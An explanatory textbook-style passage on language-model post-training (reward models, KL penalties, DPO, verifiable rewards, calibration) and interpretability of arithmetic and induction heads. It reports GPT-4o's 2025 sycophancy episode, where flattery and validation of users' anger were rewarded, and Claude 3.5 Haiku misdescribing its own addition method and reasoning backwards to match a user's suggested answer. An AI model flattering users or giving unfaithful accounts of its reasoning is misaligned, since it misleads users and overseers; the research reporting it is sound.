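The reward model predicted the contractors' preferences moderately well. Its accuracy was 72.4% on the contractors whose rankings it had trained on and 69.6% on others, while the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most pairs had only one rater, to save money. The formula also puts all responses on one scale, which hides some disagreements. If half of the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, as it would if no rater had a preference.

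The raters' instructions shaped the result too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

### The penalty and the best possible model

Training a model only to maximise reward would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because the highest average reward comes from always giving the single best-scoring response (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). In experiments, such training made text less fluent and less varied. The reward is also imperfect, and a model that moves far from ordinary text may produce responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

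Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model produced by the demonstrations. For a given prompt, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p_ref)

Here p is the new model's probability for each whole response, p_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

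The best possible p has a simple form:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

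At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. C has the highest reward, but B is still more probable because its reference probability was three times C's. Halving β gives the rewards more weight and makes C the most probable.

Calculating the objective confirms this. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The mixture in the fourth column has a reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded values, and no other mixture has a higher total.

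To prove this in general, rearrange the formula for p* to get

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term does not depend on p. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it was already known in statistics.

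The formula describes the optimum that training aims for, but real training usually stops well short of it. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, so at the optimum a reward advantage of 1 would multiply a response's relative probability by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), training with the penalty often gives much the same result as training without it and stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference.

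InstructGPT's objective also had a third term, for predicting the next token in GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Training on eight pretraining examples for each trial of reinforcement learning reduced the decline. Increasing β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance.

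### Direct preference optimization

The three-step method is cumbersome because it needs a separate reward model and the language model must keep generating new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to avoid both by using the rearranged formula for the reward.

If p is the best model for some reward, then the formula recovers that reward from p and p_ref, apart from the term β log Z. This term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so it cancels. The probability that a rater prefers response w to response l becomes

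sigmoid(β log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − β log(p(l)/p_ref(l)))

In the table, for example, with β = 1, the first logarithm for C is log(0.34/0.1), or about 1.23, and for A it is log(0.28/0.6), or about −0.77. The difference is 2, the same as the original gap in reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the negative logarithm of this probability as its loss and trains the language model on pairs of responses that people have already compared. At the start, the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more influence on the update. Once the implied reward for the preferred response exceeds the other's by 3, the pair has less than a tenth of its original influence.

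Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising, and responding in single-turn dialogue.

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but they can produce different models. PPO trains on scored responses that the model writes during training, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs. The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

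### Other sources of reward

The mathematics does not depend on people supplying the ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using principles written by people. The model compares far more pairs of responses than people could read.

For some tasks, a program can check the response and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. Researchers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The formula for the optimum still applies if there is a penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time. At β = 0.5, each correct response becomes e², or 7.4, times as probable relative to the incorrect ones, and the success rate rises to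 65%. At β = 0.2, it rises to 97%.

A checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess. At the optimum, the correct responses therefore keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the reference model. If a tenth of the correct responses originally relied on mistakes that happened to cancel out, a tenth still would after training.

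Olmo 3, the open model whose pretraining we followed, was then trained on demonstrations, next with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning, much of which used checked answers. For the reasoning version, its developers took the "preferred" response in each pair from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model. This preference training could therefore be done without anyone comparing the responses or expressing a preference between them.

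Commercial developers also combine training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was then updating the models in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI first trained a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, popularity with users, and agreement with the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave. The company says the relative weights of these signals shape the result but does not publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much weight human preferences had.

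### Whether the result is still a predictor

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales. Korbak and colleagues take this literally, treating the reference model as the prior, e^(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as an approximation of the updated probabilities. In support, they point out that reward maximisation without a penalty degrades the model, whereas some methods that bring the model closer to a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as the usual method. They conclude that the training succeeds because it matches a distribution.

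Filtering the reference model's responses can produce the same probabilities without retraining. Suppose a program draws responses from the unchanged reference model in the table and keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. Among the responses it keeps, A, B and C appear in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which is the optimum at β = 1. On this reading, the refined model predicts text as if somebody had filtered the reference model's output.

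This is a helpful way to think about the objective, but it stretches the word "predictor". The base model's probabilities estimate how often people actually wrote each continuation. Nobody has written the filtered text, and its frequencies depend on β, which developers choose because it works well. If they had chosen 0.5 instead of 1, the "correct" probability of C would have been 0.66 instead of 0.34, with the same raters and responses. Rafailov and colleagues justify departing from the human frequencies on the grounds that nobody wants an assistant to repeat a misconception as often as people believe it.

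Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, a pattern other researchers had observed. They add that it offers little guidance on settings such as the learning rate.

An InstructGPT model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but it is no longer trained only to predict that token. How refinement changes the network internally is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing activations before and after refinement.

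### What happens to the probabilities

If a model's probabilities no longer have to match frequencies, they may become a worse guide to whether its answers are right. When a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, for example, are correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

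OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result and says that instruction training and preference training can hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

Newer measurements on smaller open models show much worse calibration after post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. The calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B. The base models gave confident wrong answers to at most 0.5% of the questions. They mostly assigned low probabilities to their mistakes, whereas the post-trained models often assigned invented answers a probability of 95% or more.

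The loss is part of the explanation. Suppose a network cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and in similar cases the first of the two is right 60% of the time. Under the next-token loss, the best probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. But if the network receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for departing from the reference model, the best policy is to give the first answer every time. A penalty with β = 0.2 and reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 still raises the first answer's probability to 0.80, although it is right only 60% of the time. Marking schemes can add to the problem. If "I don't know" earns zero, as it does on most benchmarks, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

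Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, developed a fuller theory that also covers answers longer than one token. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a base model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of all the wordings of its most likely answer would reduce its next-token loss. The theory assumes that pretraining finds such easy improvements. However, the network can make this one only if it can, in effect, predict how it is likely to answer before it begins writing.

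The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason at length or after training with a different loss. The results of more than 650 evaluations mostly matched this prediction. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion weights. When they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they were underconfident, in that the most common answer was usually right even though many individual attempts reached other answers.

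The most informative comparison involved three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on demonstrations, both trained with the next-token loss, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through DPO. Preference training is therefore the likely cause of the worse calibration, at least in that family of models. The comparison does not separate the effect of DPO's loss from that of its data, because both changed at once.

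A simple correction can remove much of the overconfidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to adjust the confidence of a post-trained one, without needing the correct answers. Using the small base model Gemma-3-12B, the method cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7%. On medical questions, it cut the error of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with demonstrations and DPO from 25% to 5%. *BaseCal* (2026) explains that this method changes only the temperature applied to the model's scores. If that is enough to correct the model's confidence, much of the error was a general exaggeration. BaseCal instead tries to recover better confidence estimates from the post-trained model's activations.

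Not every model follows the pattern. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, were better calibrated than the base versions. This held for several model sizes and all three confidence measures tested. Post-training is a collection of methods, so there's no reason to expect every version of it to have the same effect.

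Rewards for checked answers do not solve the problem by themselves. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this training made models more confident and worsened their overconfidence. The reward accurately reflects whether an answer is correct, but it doesn't penalise a model for being too sure. The models tested were already badly overconfident on competition mathematics before the training, with calibration errors above 0.3, so a base model is not always well calibrated to begin with.

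### When people reward the wrong thing

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and went along with what they said instead of answering honestly. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

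The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A small change in weighting can make a harmless signal reverse the model's behaviour. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the feedback is weighted at 0.3, the honest response leads by 0.4. At 0.6, the flattering response leads by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the optimum then multiplies the original odds of the flattering response over the honest one by e², or about 7.4.

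OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. So the feedback was probably a cause, but how much it contributed is unknown. The explanation fits a 2023 study in which researchers at Anthropic found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user over a truthful one.

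OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as its training signal. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. If people's immediate reactions reward flattery, a trial based on those reactions will not detect it. OpenAI later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems of this kind block a release.

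We learn little from the episode about how the updated network produced its flattery. It might have inferred what each user believed and repeated it, or learned to write approvingly whatever the user believed. It might also have represented what earns a high score and aimed for that. Researchers could test between the first two explanations by showing the model the same argument twice, once as the user's own and once as the work of someone the user disagrees with. A model that approves of everything should praise both, while one that repeats the user's opinion should change its assessment.

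## Addition: an algorithm read in full in a small network, and in part in large ones

Researchers have looked inside networks that add because a correct answer to 37 + 48 could come from a lookup table or from adding the digits and carrying. Addition is a convenient test case because the answers are easy to check and people already know several ways to reach them, so researchers have some idea of what to look for.

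Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock, for example, is 2 o'clock. Their "clock" had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gave 7. The network received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict one token, the answer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing.

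Accuracy on the training questions soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the 70% of questions left out of training stayed low, so the network had memorised its answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, accuracy on the unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking. It shows that the network no longer relies on stored answers alone, but it doesn't show what rule the network found.

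### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two angles x and y in this form, it needs the trigonometric identities

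cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 9, the cosines are −0.866 and 0, and the sines are 0.5 and −1. The identities give 0.5 and 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle per step, here 30 degrees. The correct answer, 2, scores cos 0 = 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

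With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2 degrees apart, and a wrong neighbour would score 0.998. The network solves this problem by using several circles at once. On each, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a different number of times, called the frequency. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores:

score of c = sum over k of α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 360° × k/113

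The network learned the weights α_k. At frequency 14, each step is about 45 degrees, so the correct answer's neighbours score only 0.71. But an answer that is off by 8 lands almost back at the correct angle, because 8 × 14 is 112, and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is nearly opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. If all five circles have a weight of 1, the correct answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals 1.4.

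### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues began with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the table of vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The formula above, with fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of question and answer.

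They then changed the computation, and the results left the proposed algorithm with stronger support than most claims about a network's algorithm have. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, whereas removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been making the predictions slightly worse. When they erased the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

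The algorithm also helps to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues took snapshots of the network throughout training and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies, and how well each did on the training questions without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it depended on them increasingly, although its accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply.

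The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The rotation method can work with smaller weights than memorising needs, so weight decay favours it once it works. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, they generalised without the long delay. The measures show that gradual progress underlies the sudden jump. However, the researchers could define these measures only after finding the frequencies in the finished network, so they could not have used them to predict when the jump would come.

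### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second procedure. They called the method of adding angles the "clock" and the new one the "pizza".

A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 5 and 9 is at 210 degrees, halfway from the centre to the rim. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is on the rim at 30 degrees, and doubling gives 60 degrees, which is also 2 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza a midpoint is in.

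The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The pizza score reflects this:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 5 + 9, the extra factor is 0.5, so even the correct answer scores 0.5. For 1 + 7, the factor is zero, so every answer scores the same. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult.

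Zhong and colleagues could therefore test for the pizza algorithm by checking whether scores depended on the distance between the two numbers. They fixed one network's attention to weight all positions equally. In that network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When restricted to three circles, the network got 91.4% of questions right, while a network with ordinary attention got 100%. Both got 100% when left intact, so the accuracy of the intact networks could not distinguish them.

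Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the trained one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular codes, and 12% or fewer of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how much the clock and pizza differ. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to each network's neurons. In both, the inputs formed the same filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

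This leaves most of the rotation account intact. The final scores in the network with 113 numbers still follow the cosine formula, and removing the five frequencies still ruins its predictions. The disagreement is about where the network performs the multiplication of cosines and sines that the identities require. Nanda and colleagues attributed it to the attention heads and neurons together. If the neurons receive only a sum such as cos x + cos y, they can still approximate the products, because they replace negative sums with zero, and the expansion of the resulting function contains terms like cos x cos y.

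McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both procedures. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which, for example, a number below 91 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates. At frequency 14, the group includes the correct answer and the answers 8 away from it, and the other frequencies eliminate the wrong ones. As the theory predicts, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

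Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but the shared description is too general to predict that a pizza network will have trouble with nearly opposite numbers. The researchers do not know why networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes use every possible frequency, while those that learn their input codes use only a few.

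Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabelled each number by its exponent as a power of a fixed base and found a simple structure. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which the network can do by rotating.

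### Number codes in language models

Unlike a network trained only to add, a language model learns addition from general text and uses its weights for many other tasks too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circular codes in three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

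They found that the models encode a number as a helix, where height represents the number's size and the angle repeats at regular intervals. The code has one straight component and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59, take the last digits first. On the circle of 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 after subtracting a full turn, and 180 degrees stands for a last digit of 5. On the circle of 100, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, which stands for 95. Having both circles helps because activations are noisy, and an error of 10 degrees is almost 3 units on the circle of 100 but less than a third of a unit on the circle of 10.

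To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then inserted an activation for the original number at that position. Inserting the real activation raised the original answer's score by 8.3 at the best layer. An artificial activation built from the helix raised it by 7.2, or 86% as much, and one built with a standard compression method using the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.1. The helix recovered less of the effect on some other tasks, including only 66% when the model had to multiply by 1.5, so the models probably encode numbers in other ways too.

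In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They propose that the model uses trigonometric identities, as in the clock method. The evidence does not establish this, because the pizza method also ends with a circular code for a + b.

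Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied an overlapping set of models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's summary, Nikankin's group holds that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" in particular neurons, without any definite algorithm. For example, one neuron might favour answers that end in 5, and another might favour answers between 90 and 100.

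The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b, and a neuron that responds to every tenth value of a + b could equally be described as implementing a rule about the last digit. The accounts differ on whether such neurons together carry out one general procedure. If they do, slightly rotating the model's representation of one number should shift the answers in the same way across many sums. If the neurons instead implement separate rules, the shifts would probably be less consistent.

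### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, computes 36 + 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. They report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the model works on the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum's size, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and then for a sum near 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

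The model then combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method needs no separate carrying step, because the estimate covers the whole sum and only has to be accurate to within 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is strong evidence, because the researchers had identified the feature on a plain sum and its effect carried over to a quite different text.

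The last-digit path resembles Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of 10, and the rough estimate resembles their straight component and circle of 100. But the Anthropic researchers describe the last-digit step as a lookup in a memorised table, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as a rotation. The two groups studied different models, so both could be right. The method could also explain some of the difference, since describing activations as separate features may divide a continuous circle into discrete pieces.

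### What the model says it did

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. A graph of its answer of 95 in that conversation showed the same features as before. The model's explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the explanation describes the schoolbook procedure and leaves out the rough estimate.

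The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, and training separately produced the weights that do the sum. Predicting text does not require the explanation to match the method, so the mismatch can be explained without supposing that the model was hiding how it adds.

The mismatch can matter more when the written reasoning is supposed to justify an answer. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, and suppressing the features for 4 and 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning ended at those instead. On a similar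 problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the root, and it reached the right result whatever answer the user suggested.

### Does success on a small network carry over?

The proportion of behaviour explained falls sharply between the small networks and the language models:

| Study | Network | Proposed method | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | one layer, modulo 113 | adding angles at five frequencies | formula explains 95% of the variance in scores |
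| Zhong and colleagues | one layer, modulo 59 | averaging points on circles | formula explains 99% of the variance in scores from one circle |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | combining helices | formulas for about 1% of neurons give roughly 75% of the performance of those neurons' real activations |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Claude 3.5 Haiku | rough size and last digit in parallel | successful swap of a feature, but no overall percentage |

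These percentages measure different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran their activation-swapping tests only on sums the model got right, so the tests show little about its mistakes. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, their most accurate model, than in the other two. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 study, says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

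In *Automation Without Understanding* (July 2026), an essay on American funding for mathematics, Park argues that the success with modular addition won't carry over to frontier models. Park's reasons are that frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger and that researchers could decode the small network only because they recognised its Fourier structure.

Size alone has been less of an obstacle than this suggests. The network of Nanda and colleagues has about 226,000 weights, and GPT-J has more than 20,000 times as many. Circular number codes turned up in both, and Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea for their proposed method from the smaller network. But the explanations of larger models are less complete. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods. Anthropic's tracing method automates part of that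 work, but the company says in its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that the method shows only "a part of what happens".

Park's point about recognition is harder to answer. A small network's method for modular multiplication looked disorderly until someone tried the right mathematical description, even though the task was fully specified. Researchers studying addition could start from methods people already knew, but for much of what a language model does, such as judging whether an argument is convincing, nobody has a comparable formula to look for.

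## Induction heads: how a model learns from its own prompt

Language models contain a simple algorithm that works on text of every kind. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model makes B more probable the next time A appears. Researchers at Anthropic first worked out how this happens in two-layer models and named the attention heads that do the copying "induction heads". This copying is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its prompt without changing its weights.

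### Two heads and an invented name

Suppose a story mentions a shopkeeper called Dorvek, a name that never occurred in the training text. The name consists of two tokens, "Dor" and "vek". It has appeared once, and the text has now reached "Dor" again. The model needs two heads in different layers to predict "vek".

The first head, in an earlier layer, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that previous token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "vek" then records both that the token there is "vek" and that the token before it was "Dor".

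The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Dor", it builds its query from the current token and its keys from what the first head added. Each key represents the token before its position, so the query for "Dor" matches the key at "vek". Attention turns match scores into weights with the same exponential formula that the model uses for its output. If "vek" scores 6 points higher than each of 20 other positions, it receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. The head then copies "vek", which makes it more probable as the next token.

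A table of word statistics from the training text could not do this, because it would have no entry for "Dor" followed by "vek". The model uses a rule that training put into its weights, and takes the name from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by running models on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help predict the repeat.

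The rule still uses statistics, but it collects them from the prompt. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit counts what followed each exact match when its attention weights are very large, and combines evidence from longer and shorter matches when they are smaller. Older language programs combined evidence in a similar way when a sequence was missing from their training data.

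Whether a network learns to read answers from its context or stores them in its weights depends partly on its training data. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled images followed by one to classify. When each class of image kept the same label throughout training, the networks first learned to read labels from the context, then partly lost this ability as they stored the labels in their weights. When the labels changed with every sequence, storing them was useless, and all the networks learned to read them from the context almost perfectly.

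### A bump in the training loss

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss briefly fell faster, which left a bump in the training curve.

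The models' new mistakes also fit this explanation. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Because the timing could be a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to let each head mix the key at a position with the key from the position before. This did what the first head normally does, so a single layer was enough for induction. One-layer models, which had never shown the jump, now showed it, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

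Olsson and colleagues could not make the same case for large models, because they had no removal experiments for their largest ones and only about 15 snapshots of each from training. Removals are also harder to interpret in models with feed-forward blocks, which may depend on a head's output. Another explanation is that models learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, and that induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that then appear. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for the small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large ones.

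Their hypothesis about large models also required the heads to match patterns as well as exact tokens, and the researchers found some that did. In the 13-billion-weight model, they tested a head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. The same head also copied random sequences. So induction heads can do more than literal copying, but a few examples don't show how much of a model's in-context learning they account for.

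Later work reproduced the sudden onset in smaller settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network stayed at about 50% accuracy until induction heads formed, then quickly reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time induction heads take to form in a simplified model grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context roughly quadruples that time.

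### Codes for whole tasks

Copying can't explain everything a model does with its prompt. Given "old: new, tall: short, common:", a model may answer "rare", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call this few-shot learning, because the model picks up the task from a few examples.

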